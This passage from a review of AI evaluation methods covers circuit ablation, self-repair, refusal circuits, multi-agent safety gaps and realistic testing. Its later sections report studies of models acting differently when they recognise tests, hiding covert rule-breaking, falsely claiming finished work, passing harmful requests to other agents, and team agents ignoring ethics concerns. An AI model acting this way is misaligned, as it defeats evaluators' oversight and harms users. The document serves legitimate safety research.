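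A low score also needs to be compared with the scores of randomly chosen circuits, which are not always 0. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that such circuits score about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice tests.

### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known language model circuit. The paper examines how GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that stop just before the indirect object. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is Mary. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, a margin that makes it about 35 times as probable as the other.

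The team worked backwards from the answer. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the margin changed. They first found the heads that affected the answer directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice, others use this to direct later heads' attention away from John, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the right name less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

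To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages over sentences that had the same structure but unrelated names. The averages kept the information that a name came next, but not which name. The circuit retained a margin of 3.10, or 87% of the original. This percentage is one margin divided by the other, without first subtracting the fully ablated score from each. The team left all the MLPs running, so the heads were not completely isolated.

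When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. The team called these heads backup name movers. This ablation alone would have suggested that the model hardly used the original name movers.

High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model can use. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the two margins. The margins stayed close when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would make the margins differ most, the difference reached 3.09 points, almost as large as the original margin.

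### How the method affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other methods. They ablated either whole heads or only the connections between them, used either averages or resampled outputs, and ablated either at every token or only at the tokens specified in the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and on many of the sentences included in the 87% average, the circuit's margin was far too large or too small.

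The correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a small network that other researchers had compiled from a known program for calculating what share of the letters so far are x. One connection in it carries only the position of each letter. This connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the information intact because the third letter is third in every input, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes on this network because they used resampling, while the answer key assumed zero ablation. With a matching key, all three found the circuit perfectly.

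One response is to report several methods together, as the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) does. But several scores can all be higher for the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the more faithful one also reproduced the full model's answers better on new prompts. The study used four tasks in ordinary language models and four automatic methods for finding circuits. The circuit that did worse on new prompts had the higher main faithfulness score in 18% of pairs under resampling, 28% under mean ablation and 41% under zero ablation.

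Choosing at random would pick the worse circuit about half the time, so zero ablation was little help. However, the team also used resampling to test the circuits on new prompts, which gives the resampling score an advantage. Zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When the team compared the published name circuit with altered versions of it, the worse one had the higher faithfulness score 34% of the time under mean ablation and 4% under zero ablation. The mistakes under resampling were usually small. Among the automatically found circuits, choosing the worse one reduced agreement with the full model by an average of less than two percentage points.

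Geng and colleagues attribute these mistakes to "context distortion", meaning that ablating what lies outside a circuit also changes the circuit's inputs. They tested this on 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had consistently ranked wrongly. For each pair, they restored some of the signals that the intact model would have supplied, without changing the circuits themselves. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and the same restoration also worked on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing signals, typically the inputs to a single part, was enough.

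This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but the 96% probably overstates how often they are the main cause. The team tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to succeed, and many of the pairs were close to begin with. Researchers could test how specific the effect is by checking how often similar restorations turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

Choosing an ablation value, which replaces a removed component's output, is like choosing the fluid around a brain slice, since both set the conditions in which the remaining parts work. A neuroscientist can aim for one natural calcium level, but the natural output of an attention head changes with every prompt. The AI researcher knows that output exactly but can't restore it for every removed component, because that would rebuild the full model.

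### Predicting the full model on new inputs

Geng and colleagues found that the name circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time on new sentences of the same kind. This is compatible with the large variation that Miller and colleagues found, because a circuit can produce the right name by the wrong margin. Another published circuit, which fills in the documentation of Python functions, matched the full model's answers only 34% of the time.

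Rai and colleagues tested circuits on inputs less similar to those used to find them. They wrote versions of a task that differed in wording, complexity or subject, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on the others. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks about one box. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

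Both circuits carried over in 43 of 136 pairs of versions, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The team counted any loss larger than the noise as a failure, so some were probably small. Still, a researcher who found a circuit using one kind of question often couldn't assume that the model answers similar questions the same way.

A circuit may also combine several mechanisms without its score showing it. Rai and colleagues ran a circuit-finding method on a mixture of addition problems and box questions. The circuit it found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as circuits found for each task separately. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the model evidently handled the two tasks differently.

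Understanding a circuit can help predict an error in the full model. Wang and colleagues' circuit finds the answer by ruling out the name that appears twice, so it should make more errors if both names appear twice. When the team added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the full model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the additional sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The team acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

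### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer of attention heads at a time while the model completed factual statements. Later layers compensated most when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. In part, this was because a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some later MLPs that normally reduce the answer's logit also reduced it less.

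Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads and ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through any later part. Then

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

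They found self-repair in many heads across several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the right token more strongly after the ablation than before. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

Part of the effect comes from LayerNorm, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before calculating the logits. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. If ablating the head shrinks the divisor by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 / 0.98 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct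 effect on average, though they considered the figure rough.

They also traced some self-repair to particular neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier heads. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no backup component has taken over.

### Backups or counterweights

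Two papers from 2026 extend these explanations in different directions. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat self-repair as the work of backups, which matter little until something else fails. To find them, the team ablates the main circuit first and scores every other head by

growth = effect of ablating the head after the main circuit is gone − effect in the intact model

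They tested this on GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers. If we pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, the backup has the higher score 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 67%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, no better than guessing. The response therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does.

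In these tests, removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team then held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in those outputs had helped preserve the answer. The method worked less well outside this well-studied circuit. In 11 of 12 tests on other circuits and prompts, growth had a positive rank correlation with a separate measure of repair, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

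Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many apparent backups are counterweights that respond to the main signal all the time. Ablation then reveals what they were already doing, and nothing needs to switch on. These counterweights resemble Rushing and Nanda's cancelling neurons, but Ahmad and colleagues propose the mechanism as a general rule.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The team could set such a neuron to any value v, and described the result as a dose:

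λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is the neuron's normal value for the statement, and m is the midpoint between that value and its value for the opposite statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the true-or-false signal, and −1 reverses it.

Zero ablation can reverse or strengthen a neuron's signal instead of deleting it. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation of the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −2, so the neuron now signals "false" twice as strongly as it normally would for a false statement. For the false statement, the dose is (0 − 4) / (2 − 4) = +2, which doubles the original signal.

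Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later parts of the network, mostly neurons, contributed to the right answer at each dose. Their proposed rule is a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

where own is the part's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is the strength of its response. A counterweight has a negative γ, so it helps the right answer more as the main signal weakens.

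### Evidence that separates the two views

Whether a later part is a backup or a counterweight, it should contribute more once the main circuit is gone, and holding it at its original output should undo some of the repair. Gong and colleagues' freezing test therefore can't distinguish the two. Partial ablation is more informative, because a backup that switches on after a failure should do little until the signal drops below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to any drop.

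Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of the part's full range. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Parts that the weights connected more strongly to the main neuron also tended to have larger responses, with a rank correlation of 0.73. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these parts, but they don't establish an exact straight line, since other smooth curves could pass near the same five points.

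Results from the name circuit are more mixed. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test there followed the line, all as counterweights, and the other three may work differently. Gong and colleagues found that when they removed one, two and then three name movers, the backups contributed progressively more, as expected if their response is proportional. The backups' direct contribution of 0.57 in the intact model shows that they were already active and, as a group, pushing the model toward the right answer. A counterweight in Ahmad and colleagues' sense can also push toward the right answer, because only its slope has to be negative.

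The studies also disagree about rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. Ahmad's team probably got a lower figure because they reversed a signal instead of removing it, and reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. When Gong and colleagues blocked rescaling, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling can't explain most of the repair in the name circuit.

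The evidence favours counterweights for true-or-false questions, where Ahmad and colleagues tested them most thoroughly. Their study looked at a single answer token, so the rule may not hold when a model writes a long answer. On either view, the effect of ablating a head can be much smaller than the head's effect in the intact model.

### Circuits for refusing harmful requests

Researchers have begun to look for circuits behind safety-relevant behaviour. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals alone, whereas the refusal direction described earlier is a pattern across the whole residual stream. The study used three models that had received no safety training but still refused some harmful requests. An algorithm selected neurons so that the model would refuse with only those neurons active and comply with only the remaining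 ones. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the candidate neurons, and the researchers zero-ablated the rest.

| Model | Refusals by the full model | Refusals by the isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% |

The requests came from a different dataset from the one used to find the circuits, so the ability to refuse carried over to new requests. But the isolated result was off by 52 to 84 percentage points as a prediction of the full model's behaviour. In the full model, other neurons push the output towards compliance and often outweigh the circuit. The algorithm had also selected the circuit specifically for refusal. A circuit that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also score 100%, so this result doesn't show that the circuit can recognise harm.

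Removing the circuit from the full model almost eliminated refusals, while removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. Separate searches on the same model found different circuits, which shared on average only 26% of the neurons that appeared in either one. Even if each circuit can produce refusals alone, removing one may disable the others because they all need the shared neurons.

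Yu and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was useful in the full model. They restricted safety training to the circuit's neurons in three models, using two training methods. Compared with ordinary safety training, this reduced a measure of harmful answers by 63% and refusals of harmless requests by 58% on average. It also worked better than training an equally large random set of neurons. This is stronger evidence that the circuit matters than its perfect refusal rate in isolation, because the rest of the model was running.

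An ablation can also change how a model refuses without changing whether it does. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that ablating 50 of the about 350,000 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the format of the answer for 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model still almost never complied. An evaluator who recognised refusals only by their usual wording could have mistaken these neurons for the ones that keep the model safe.

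## Evidence from assembled and deployed AI systems

Evaluators can also test a whole AI system, or record what it does in use, and compare the results with tests of its parts.

### Models, agents and deployed systems

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see what they can establish about AI systems that help plan and direct military operations. It distinguishes three levels. The model interprets text and chooses actions. An agent is a model plus its memory, tools and the software that runs it in a loop, so that the result of one action informs the next. The deployed system consists of the agents, the people who operate them and the organisation they work in. The gap described earlier, in which chat refusals did not carry over to tool calls, is between the model and the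 agent.

Engineers normally test each part, then test only what each new level adds. Richard and colleagues argue that this works only if a part behaves much the same once installed and engineers know in advance how the parts will interact. In ordinary software, engineers fix the format of messages between parts and can test it. An AI agent, however, writes each message to another agent anew, and the second agent's tests may have included nothing like it.

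In one of the paper's scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, a strike and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans are based on different positions for the same forces. Testing the agents one at a time can't reveal this fault, because it exists only once the plans are combined.

Tests of a whole system can miss real effects because results vary from run to run. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. If a change to a team of agents raised its rate of unsafe acts from 10% to 15%, an evaluator would need about 680 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs is practical for short chat answers but much harder for a team that works for hours on each run.

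### Agents that are safe alone

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents can each pass their own tests and still be unsafe together, so organisations need to test the group. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that this is possible in principle. It constructs two agents that are each safe on every input when they run alone, but request a dangerous program when they run together. For example, one agent might only send a password, and the other might run the program only when another agent sends that password. The proof doesn't show how often real agents combine in this way.

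Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested the argument on twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics. Ten ask for a consulting proposal and draw on cases that US regulators brought against companies, such as a bank that grew through discriminatory lending. The other two ask for software. One copy of Claude Opus 4.1 did each task alone, and a team of copies did the same task in roles such as manager and cost analyst. In the consulting tasks, the researchers told the single copy to simulate a discussion among the same roles, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference between the single copy and the team.

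An AI judge scored the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. On average, the single copy scored 2.92 points higher than the teams. It refused more often, and refusals received the top score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which came from teams, found a similar gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single copy 0.72 and the teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI judge.

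One reason, the transcripts suggest, is that agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. When another agent raised a concern, they sometimes ignored it and stopped emailing that agent.

The gap depended on the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 (on the scale from 0 to 1) on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on one software task. On the other software task it stayed at 0.14, because the single copy and the team improved equally. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models, but these were weak tests because GPT-4.1 already scored poorly alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its teammates correctly formatted emails.

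### Larger gaps in newer models

Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the two software tasks, usually with about 30 runs of each set-up. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

In one task, the program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27. The average cost is then at least

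(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The goals therefore conflict. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches. In the other task, the program recommends 50 news articles, and its safety score is the share that aren't misinformation. The table shows how far the team's average score fell below the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis task (percentage points) | News task (percentage points) |
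|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the sepsis task. A developer who measured the gap only on the news task would have chosen it for a team and been badly wrong about the sepsis task. So even a comparison of part and whole may not carry over to a new task.

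Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own assignment and none takes responsibility for overall safety. An AI annotator read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for those three behaviours.

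That adjustment can't prove the cause, because the researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them at random. The annotator also knew how each run had ended, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

A restoration experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers had the manager write safety requirements for the whole program and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

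### When one agent delegates to another

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful requests. In one condition, the model answered alone. In the other, one copy of the model received the request and could delegate work to a second copy, which saw only its assignment. The second column of numbers shows how many assignments the second copy carried out in full. The last column shows how many requests the first copy passed on with the harmful intent intact.

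| Model | Complied fully alone | Second copy completed its assignment | First copy passed on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% | 65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% | 16% |

An evaluator who tested the models alone would have picked Qwen as the safest, but with delegation it had the second-highest rate of completed assignments. Two weaknesses in the comparison make this apparent ranking error less certain. The first copy's instructions added pressure to perform, such as a deadline, which the single model didn't face. The delegation figure also includes assignments that the first copy had rewritten to remove the harm.

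The second weakness matters most for GPT-5. If we count only assignments that kept the harmful intent, its rate with delegation is at most 2%, compared with 22% alone. Ying and colleagues think the rewriting was often incomplete, so the true rate may lie between 2% and 37%. Delegation could therefore have made GPT-5 either safer or less safe. DeepSeek's rate could still have doubled on the stricter count. Claude's rate fell on both counts, so a team can be safer than its members.

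A remedy can also work for one model and backfire for another. When the researchers made delegation traceable to the agent responsible, the rate at which DeepSeek passed on harmful requests fell from 65% to 6%. The same change raised GPT-5's rate of completed assignments from 37% to 53%.

Sometimes a test of one agent predicts how the whole system will behave. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a system failed about as often as its weakest agent did alone. If one agent reads the evidence and the others see only its summary, they cannot correct its mistakes. Testing that agent is then like testing the permission check described earlier, because in each case everything has to pass through the part being tested.

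### Hazards that overlap

Adding up separate effects can also overestimate a problem. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted four kinds of hazard in the surroundings of 16 models working as agents. One was prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. The drops in task completion from each hazard alone added up to 67.3 percentage points, but the hazards together lowered completion by only 38.2 points.

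Together, the hazards therefore did about 29 points less harm than the sum of their separate effects, probably because several of them broke the same tasks and a task can fail only once. In the earlier invented example, tools and memory did more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, so adding up the effects can overestimate or underestimate the combined harm.

An agent may also avoid a hazard by never reaching it. More capable agents got further into their tasks and so met more hazards. An evaluator who doesn't check whether the agent saw the planted instruction could mistake a weak agent for a careful one.

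### The US election test

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the testers analysed 151,872 answers to common voter questions about 63 races. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, states that in October 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

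Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). A developer interface lets programmers build their own products around a model, and it may leave out instructions, search tools or filters that the company's own app includes. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website.

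If that is right, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. Sending the same questions through both routes on the same day could settle this, since answers and election rules change over time.

The share of wrong answers that voters get also depends on which products they use. If 80% of their questions went to ChatGPT and 20% to Claude, about 15% of the answers would be wrong at the rates above. If the shares were reversed, about 29% would be wrong.

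### Biology novices with AI help

For some risks, the assembled system includes a person. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) tested models alone on difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. These scores raised the concern that a model could give a beginner an expert's skills.

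In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or only the internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

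Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the internet group's rate. On one of the individual tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

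The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. A benchmark question already describes the problem, but a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, recognise bad advice and then carry out good advice by hand. The trial doesn't show which of these steps limited the AI group. It also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more.

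Experiments like this are also hard to make precise. People can't be reset as a model can, so Hong and colleagues had to compare different novices, whose skills varied.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Evaluators sometimes remove part of a system on purpose. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models practise attacks. The institute turned off both OpenAI models' safeguards and told them to break into a simulated company. Both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

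A model with its safeguards on might have refused, and the institute would have learned little about its skill. Attackers may also get around safeguards, so governments and developers need to know what a model could do for someone who succeeds.

The result sets a minimum for what the models can do under those conditions. It supports the claim that the behaviour can occur, which is the most modest of the three kinds of claim discussed earlier. The task was easier in some ways because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access. But the institute had hardened the network and planted no weaknesses in it.

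To predict harm outside the test, an evaluator would need something like

successful attacks = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of breaking into a defended network

The cyber range gives evidence only about the last term, and probably overestimates it for networks that are equally hard to enter but have active defenders. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and the last term is 30%. Then 30 attacks will succeed if 1% of attempts get past the safeguards, and 300 will succeed if 10% do. Improving the cyber range would not narrow that difference, because the difference comes from the safeguards.

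Failure in such a test can be more informative about the full system than success. If a model can't complete an attack with no safeguards, no defenders and generous help, adding safeguards and defenders should not make it succeed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into this network, but better tools or more computing time might have changed the result. An evaluator therefore has to try hard to make the model succeed before treating its failure as reassuring.

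### Models that recognise tests

A test with its context restored is still unrealistic if the model can distinguish it from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models were better at recognising tests with tools and several steps than tests in plain chat.

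*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the average rate of these actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

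By 2026, models recognised tests often enough to limit what evaluators could conclude. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it mentioned being tested so often that the results could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

More trials of the same kind can't correct this error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The evaluator will measure a rate of 0.5%.

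### Evaluations built from real use

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations, as OpenAI describes in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Its researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, delete the last reply and have the new model write another. An automated grader then checks the new replies for misbehaviour. Because the prompts resemble those the new model will receive after release, they give it few clues that it is being tested.

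In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI compared models on conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic. It reported deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's when GPT-5 used extended reasoning. Deception includes claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Because the sample resembles real traffic, these figures are closer to the rate in actual use than results from invented prompts would be.

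A replayed conversation doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new model, whose earlier replies might have led the conversation elsewhere. Noorain and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that supply a correct history of tool calls. Past conversations also can't cover a tool that users don't have yet, and they contain few examples of rare harms.

Other evaluations use real work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often an AI agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Measurements of whole systems can therefore go out of date within about a year, as scores on isolated tests do.

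Incidents in deployed systems provide evidence without any test. *Worse Together* (2026) cites a swarm of agents that hijacked a public wiki. Such an incident proves that a harm can happen, but nobody can calculate how often it happens without also counting the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### What isolated tests do better

Testing whole systems takes many runs, even for a narrow range of models and tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues compared 15 main set-ups, including the single agents, on two software tasks with five models from one company. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of about 4,500 runs, most of them with nine agents.

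Isolated tests are much easier to repeat. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, explain that a multiple-choice benchmark can use the probability a model assigns to each answer, so it needs no human graders and gives the same result each time. Developers can run it after every change, as programmers do with unit tests, which check one small piece of code. If a model's score drops by 20 points after its developers refresh the training data, they know something has broken, whether or not the score predicts anything about the product.

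Developers also have to make choices before there is a product to test. They may need to pick a model before building its tools, or a reward model before training a policy. El Filali and Bedar recommend starting with small, imperfect test sets at this stage, because changes tend to have large effects and the causes of failures are easier to isolate.

Finding causes is harder in the full system. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, note that agents can reach the same result by very different routes. They cite an experiment in which a controller limited to fully on or fully off scored as well as ordinary controllers on standard tests, though it could have damaged a real machine. They recommend changing one feature of a controlled environment at a time and observing how the agent's actions change. A task-completion score would not reveal differences in how agents reach a result, even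 if the evaluator tested the fully assembled system.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose measuring ten broad cognitive abilities, including memory, attention and reasoning, and comparing AI systems with people on each. They also consider it critical to test a system before deployment on the work it will do, and say that cognitive tests can't replace this.

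They would even run the cognitive tests on the whole system, including its built-in tools, instead of on the model alone, because developers often don't disclose how a system works and its parts may be hard to separate. But tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. Evaluators would have to decide which tools to allow for each test and give the human comparison group the same ones.

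Unlike cutting a brain slice, a memory test can isolate one ability through the choice of task while leaving the system intact, so it avoids the errors that come from removing parts. The evaluator still has to infer how well the system will perform at real work, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how a weakness in each ability affects that performance.
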